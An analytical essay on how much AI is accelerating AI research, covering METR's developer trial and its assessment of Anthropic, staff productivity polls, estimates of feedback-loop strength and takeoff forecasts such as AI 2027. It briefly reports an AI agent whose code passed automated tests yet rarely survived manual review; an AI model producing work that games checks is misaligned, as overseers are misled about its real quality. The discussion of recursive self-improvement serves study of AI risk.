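Benchmark trends show how fast models improve, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI's help with research. Measuring that help requires evidence about the research process, such as how long tasks take with and without AI, or how a company's rate of progress changes once its staff rely on AI.

### A controlled trial with software developers

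METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Because every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

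IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. When they could use AI, the tasks took 19% longer, but afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* calls this a snapshot of AI in early 2025. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both older than GPT-5. In February 2026 METR reported on a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR considered the estimates unreliable.

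The original trial is therefore out of date as a measure of how much AI helps, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the tasks alone. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review, so scores on automatically checked tasks can exaggerate how useful an agent's work is.

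### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after its researchers came to rely on AI. This is the nearest substitute for comparing Anthropic with an identical company that has no AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

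METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the year from October 2025 as in the previous two years.

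METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team disagreed somewhat.

### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

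Other ways of analysing the benchmark scores give figures both above and below 1.9. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical report for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a smaller rise in the growth rate.

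| Analysis | Growth in scores compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| dprkay's fit, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing its models with theirs would understate its progress.

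All these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration seems likely. But its size is much less certain than the 95% interval suggests, because that interval covers only uncertainty within one method. The growth rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation.

dprkay's fit answers part of the question about whether Claude Mythos Preview was a step or a bend. A step alone does not fit the scores of the later, unreleased models, but a step and a bend together fit quite well. Such a step would be small by Grace's standard. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's release, puts its size in the title. It would have put Anthropic about six months ahead of its previous trend.

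### What caused the acceleration

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic increases its training compute every year, and did so before October 2025 too. Steady growth, such as fourfold a year, would have contributed the same amount to each year's progress, so compute could have made the trend steeper only if its growth rate had changed. METR could check for such a change in Anthropic's internal figures.

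Outside observers had not been able to rule out extra computing power as the explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more computing power than the trend implied, and that progress might slow again once computing power returned to trend. METR's finding makes this unlikely to explain the whole year, but it applies only to training compute. More chips for experiments could also speed up research without any help from AI.

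METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

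Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against causes that raise capability once, but a weaker one against a new training method that lets developers keep improving their models at a faster rate.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed such a cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment appeared. The public ECI began rising faster in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's models began improving faster, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by practicing on many problems with checkable answers. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have adopted the same method later.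 AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

Recent progress at OpenAI gives this explanation some support. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we would expect a noticeable effect at OpenAI, whose researchers also use advanced agents. But OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen only slightly faster than the public one since August 2025. However, OpenAI's agents may be less useful for research than Anthropic's, or OpenAI may have fewer chips to spare for extra experiments. METR saw internal data on this kind of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but it has not published its reasons.

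### Bottlenecks and autonomous research

METR found no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. The absence of known bottlenecks is one reason METR sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

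People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that AI might make such contributions soon.

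If this description is accurate, AI can substantially speed up progress long before it replaces researchers. Smooth models such as Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's predict this, and it would be evidence against the view that the feedback loop has no visible effect until AI can do everything.

### Evidence the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not the main evidence for attributing it to AI or expecting it to continue.

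Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His explanation is reasonable, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

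METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free during the project. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

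AECI favours tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to verify. In its November update on time horizons, METR found that AI performed much worse on work that requires judgement, so a doubled rate of progress on AECI may not mean a doubled rate on everything that matters for research. The bias could also go the other way, because according to METR's summary of the assessment, growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

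### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions:

- Overall capability progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
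- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's case on this subject in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

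Anthropic's public risk report for August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

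In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic has since said, in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on how we read the second condition. METR's central guesses imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which is enough if AI only has to be the main reason for a doubling, but slightly too little if AI alone has to double the rate. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the question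 within weeks.

### What staff report and how good AI's research is

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmark trend shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

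The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce the estimate of 12 to about 8, which is still a very large gain. But there is no reason to expect the same error here. Imagining how a month of research would have gone without AI tools is much harder than recalling how long a bug fix usually takes, because the tools have changed which projects people attempt.

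Responses to such polls also depend on what people mean by productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under its strict test, AI provides that gain if the company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for its technical staff doing everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

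Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make this estimate, and the share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of the research and did not help with the rest, researchers would have about a third more time for the remaining work. The total gain could be far larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead.

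In an independent test, AI agents were much better at doing the work of research than at producing a good result. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects.

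Two cases are too few to show how often AI research succeeds, and the models used were weaker than Anthropic's best internal ones. But the outcome fits the AI Futures Model's distinction between coding ability and research taste. It is also consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, because AI can greatly speed up experiments while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

### Why researchers speed up more than progress does

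A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it 12 times as fast, the whole job would run only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

Cotra explains how even a researcher who does everything faster will speed up overall progress by a smaller factor. Her calculation has three steps.

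1. Better software is only one source of progress. Effective compute also grows because developers use more computing power. If each source supplied half of the old growth, and growth in computing power stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the entire speed-up.
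2. Software research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the gain in research is the square root of the gain in labour. A two- to threefold gain in research then requires labour to speed up four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Researchers therefore need larger and larger gains from AI to keep progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that after several months they might now need a tenfold speed-up.

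Tenfold is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. It provides only weak support, however, because the result depends heavily on the second step. If labour has weight *a* in research and experiments have weight 1 − *a*, speeding up research by a factor of *g* requires labour to speed up by *g*^(1/*a*):

| Weight of labour (*a*) | Labour speed-up needed to double research | Labour speed-up needed to triple research |
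|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Nobody has measured this weight directly, and it may change as labour becomes abundant. AI might also help researchers choose better experiments. Each discovery would then require less computing power, and the same acceleration would need a smaller gain in labour.

Cotra imagines a tenfold speed-up as each researcher having ten days to work for every day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers is different, because a larger team duplicates work and spends more time on coordination. An equal gain might not be achievable through any amount of hiring.

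### What a doubled rate means for the three families

If METR's estimate is right, capability at Anthropic has not grown at one constant rate. This counts against the simplest exponential model there, but it is compatible with other smooth-exponential models, which allow the rate to rise. In dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI now rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. METR's estimate describes the trend with one straight line before that date and a steeper one after it, and a straight line on this kind of index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

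A model with a singularity needs growth to keep accelerating, and one year of data after the bend is too little to show this. Suppose AECI is rising at 29 points a year at the start of the coming year. There are three simple possibilities for what happens next:

| What happens to the growth rate | Points gained in the coming year |
|---|---|
| It returns to its earlier level | 15 |
| It stays where it is | 29 |
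| It rises steadily and doubles within the year | 42 |

Even these outcomes could be hard to tell apart. The top of METR's 95% interval corresponds to a constant rate of about 43 points a year, so a gain of 42 points might mean only that METR's central estimate was too low. To rule that out, researchers would need to see the rate rise within the new period, on benchmarks that the models haven't saturated.

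Physics-grounded models are also consistent with a doubling of progress, provided it comes before their limits take hold. METR did not find a bottleneck, which is weak evidence that these limits won't stop progress within a year. But if the reports of a 12-fold increase are even roughly right, a very large increase in labour has only doubled progress, as we would expect if the supply of experiments already limits research.

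Generation times might separate the families better, but the public evidence about them is thin. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October. These short intervals may not show a very fast loop, because dprkay infers from the models' dates that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their pretraining with public models. Anthropic may therefore be repeating the later stages of training more often while pretraining takes as long as before.

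Rodriguez reports that METR's findings led some experts to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. Forecasting a runaway loop still requires an assumption about what happens after the first doubling. In its summary, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but only as a reason its estimate might be too low.

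## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

A software loop run entirely by AI on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only if r is above 1, meaning that software efficiency more than doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If past progress was steady, rearranging the equation for steady exponential growth gives an estimate of r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

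For example, if efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

### Measuring r from past research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort on language models in two ways. Counting published papers gave a central estimate for r of about 1.9. The other measure combined the growth of OpenAI's staff (2.3-fold a year) and computing power (3.7-fold a year) since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it takes roughly that share of research spending. By this measure, effort grew 3.2-fold a year while efficiency tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96. The estimate is therefore well above the threshold or just below it, depending on how we measure effort.

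Estimates for other kinds of software vary as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
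| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Counting only language papers or one company's staff leaves out work from other fields that language models use. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so including it would raise r. Their measure of efficiency is only an average growth rate, so they have to assume that progress was steady, which may not be true since reasoning models were introduced.

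Small errors matter because the estimates are close to the threshold. In Jones's model, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%. After ten doublings, growth is twice as fast as at the start in the first case and half as fast in the second.

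A value just above 1 also makes growth accelerate very gradually. With Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 and a β of 0.5, software efficiency would have to double about 29 times before its growth rate doubled.

The ratio also leaves out generation time, so past values of r can't show whether AI could keep training its successors faster, as Eth and Davidson suggest. Those values also can't rule out a change in returns at higher levels of capability, which Ord warns about in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

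### More AI researchers and better ones

Jones's model treats many weak researchers as equal to fewer strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this would let enough first-year computer science students outperform one of the world's best AI researchers. His own model divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

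An explosion requires the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability to each be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains mainly from the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07.

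For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. In his calibration, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to computing power. The resulting return is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and 49% produced an explosion. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. Uncertainty about efficiency progress affected the result most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about the growth of time horizons had almost no effect, so the faster growth in METR's November update would change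 little.

Tadepalli's largest omission is computing power for experiments. He counts only the chips that run AI researchers and says his model can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. If research effort grew 3.2-fold a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's measure that includes computing power, his estimate of the return to efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

### Whether extra researchers can replace experiments

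The effect of limited experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula combines computing power K and labour L, here with equal weights:

research effort = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At a σ of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If computing power stays fixed, additional labour multiplies research effort as follows:

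| Elasticity (σ) | Tenfold labour | Hundredfold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The threshold for an explosion changes too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an r above 1 is enough only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, labour has one-third, so r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment by dividing their estimates by three, which lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their estimates below 1.

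If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The analysis estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, it should be easy to substitute one for the other, and σ should be high. The first version put σ at 2.58, which means that companies used six times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halved.

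The second version counted experiments instead of computing power. Experiments on leading models need more computing power as the models grow, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose even as computing power got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions use the same 27 yearly observations but reach opposite conclusions.

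Neither version is reliable. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result so much. The second version has a serious data problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments that the second version is meant to study. They also had to guess many of the wages, and their staff numbers include people who don't do research.

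The assumed ratio may be badly wrong. After the study was published, Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other research runs took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could.

If better researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from tests one-thousandth of its size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single improvement of this kind raises the limit on progress, but to remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

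The recent acceleration at Anthropic is slight evidence against the tightest limits. Cotra calculates that for progress to have doubled, as METR estimates, software research must run two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power have equal weights and σ is 0.5, more labour alone could at most double the speed of research. But if computing power has only one-third of the weight, more labour could triple it at most, so the evidence doesn't rule out a low σ.

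Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the limit directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### How much stronger each model makes the next

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a formula for substitution. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, whatever the reason. Their September 2026 model contains three kinds of feedback:

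- Existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find.
- Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research.
- More capable AI earns money, which pays for data and for more chips for training, experiments and AI researchers.

The strength of a loop is the product of the effects along it. For the software loop, progress accelerates without extra outside inputs if:

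r × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They base the third term on the relation between effective compute and the ECI. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which makes the term 6.5 in their units. One extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

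The paper then estimates the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. If research effort had also grown fourfold over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%, and the loop would have 56% of the strength it needs. The true figure is probably lower, because the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, according to the paper.

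The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all stages of model development. Keeping the other inputs the same gives these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
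| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

At the highest estimate, the software loop would already keep accelerating on its own. But some of that efficiency gain may have come from faster growth in research effort, which would bring the estimate of r back down.

Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because early language models gave researchers almost no help and recent ones give a great deal. In tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase shows that OpenAI finds AI coding more valuable, but not how much more research it gets from each improvement in capability.

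Anthropic's later staff polls are weak evidence, and they don't clearly show a stronger loop. The estimated productivity gain doubled to 12-fold between Claude Mythos 5 and a newer internal model. To meet the threshold of 15% per point, that doubling would have to result from an improvement of no more than 4.5 points, which takes Anthropic about eight weeks at its recent rate of 29 points a year. If the two models were three or four months apart, each point added 7% to 10%, about the same as before.

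The calculation also leaves out the economic loops, which are slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres. In the full model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up. If the software loop's strength is 0.56, the economic loops need to supply only another 0.44 for progress to accelerate. A software loop below the threshold therefore doesn't rule out acceleration for AI companies or the economy as a whole.

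A loop above the threshold may also fade. Suppose AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power. Even if that process came to need no computing power, total efficiency would only double. A program already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can also only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In one extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If real algorithms behaved like this, AI could keep discovering better ones, but models would not improve until developers had more chips.

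The loop might also speed up AI research without doing much for other work, because it depends only on abilities that help to improve AI, such as programming and optimisation. If judgement and learning from experience improve more slowly, the economic effects would be smaller.

### Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak

In a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, his range implies a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, although this is one way to reconstruct his claim, not his own derivation. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other two terms, each ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, research would become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

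Naam's range is near the lower end of the gains in a METR survey published in May 2026, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. It is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The range is therefore plausible for typical technical workers, but more doubtful for a leading AI company.

METR's November report is a better basis for the estimate than staff surveys. A two- to threefold increase in the pace of software research, spread over 16 ECI points, implies a loop strength of about 0.28 to 0.45. The loop would need to be about 2.2 to 3.6 times stronger to reach 1.

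But 16 points may be too few, because METR's report includes later, unreleased models. At the rates in that report, Anthropic's best models have gained about 39 points since early 2025. Spreading the same increase over 39 points makes the loop 5.5 to 9 times too weak, close to Naam's range. Both calculations ignore that ideas get harder to find. Research effort must therefore have risen by more than research output, so the loop is probably stronger than these figures suggest.

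The report also changes the estimate of r. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress two to three times faster would mean that efficiency at Anthropic now grows between 9-fold and 27-fold a year. Because AI has added to the research effort, it would be a mistake to put those figures into the ratio with research effort unchanged, which would give an r of 2 to 3. The simple ratio also assumes steady growth, which METR's finding contradicts. The report does not directly measure σ or how strongly efficiency affects capability, so Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs remain uncertain.

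Naam supports his case with evidence that AI can't yet work alone. Even among research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents at OpenAI completed only 86% without help. In Anthropic's data, AI helped with or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none with full autonomy. These figures are evidence against fully automated research soon. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the present feedback loop, which doesn't require full autonomy.

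The gap may also close faster than "five to ten times" suggests, because the strength of the loop is the product of three terms. Doubling each term would make the loop eight times stronger.

### A shortage of training data

Estimates of r usually attribute better software to research, but some of the gain comes from better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most algorithmic progress. If half of the efficiency growth in Tadepalli's estimate came from data that AI couldn't produce itself, the return to efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.53. Other researchers believe that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

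AI can already produce useful data where answers are easy to check. It can write many mathematics problems, attempt them and keep the verified solutions for training. In simulated environments, it can practise a task far more often than it could in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, while data generation, by some guesses, uses around 20% of their computing power.

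Davidson expects AI research to overcome the data shortage by finding ways for AI systems to learn from fewer examples. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars, so more efficient learning must be possible. He thinks an algorithm that learned quickly across many digital tasks might need only a small amount of human data for physical work.

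Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. AI research involves judging which experiments to run, coordinating teams and managing huge computing clusters, and people often can't write down how they do these things. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Collecting the first recordings would take months, the first attempt to train an AI on them would probably fail, and repeated attempts could add several years to a takeoff.

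Data for narrower skills can be scarce too. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for AI companies. He says environments for teaching models to resist malicious instructions require experts in attacking AI systems, and few such experts are available to hire. Building environments too quickly produces poor ones.

Transformer also describes a circular problem with artificial data. A model that doesn't understand messy real-world work can't generate realistic examples of it. Learning from fewer examples would help most where some good examples already exist, and much less where someone first has to do the work and wait for the result. Coding is therefore likely to improve sooner than the judgement needed to run a long research programme, whose success may take years to measure. METR found no data bottleneck at Anthropic, but its finding covers only the next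 12 months, too short a period to test Reed's prediction of delays lasting several years.

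## Forecasts and expert judgement as evidence

Nobody knows the exact strength of the feedback loop, the supply of useful training data or the shortest possible generation time, so anyone who forecasts a takeoff has to assume a value for each. A forecast with a date therefore tests many assumptions at once. A wrong forecast doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and a forecast can be right because two errors cancelled out.

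### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo had described the following four years fairly well. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence soon follows. Progress is smooth, with a rising growth rate.

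In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that the date and general shape of the acceleration in *AI 2027* were meant to be reasonable, while many of the specific events were individually unlikely. The scenario was also somewhat faster than its writers' median forecasts, although most of them thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely time.

Several people have since compared the scenario with events, but they compared different quantities.

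| Assessment | Quantity compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check, autumn 2025 | Predictions for mid-2025 | About one month behind |
| Authors' grading, February 2026 | Average pace across the predictions for 2025 | 65% of the predicted pace |
| Same grading | Revenue of leading AI companies | 80% of the prediction |
| Same grading | How much AI speeds up research ("uplift") | 17% of the prediction |
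| Authors' statement, November 2026 | AI's effect on the overall pace of progress | Five months ahead, if METR is right |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest to verify.

The 65% figure implies a delay of about a year. In the scenario, AI replaces human programmers in about March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the replacement would take 35 months, until early 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives 2028.

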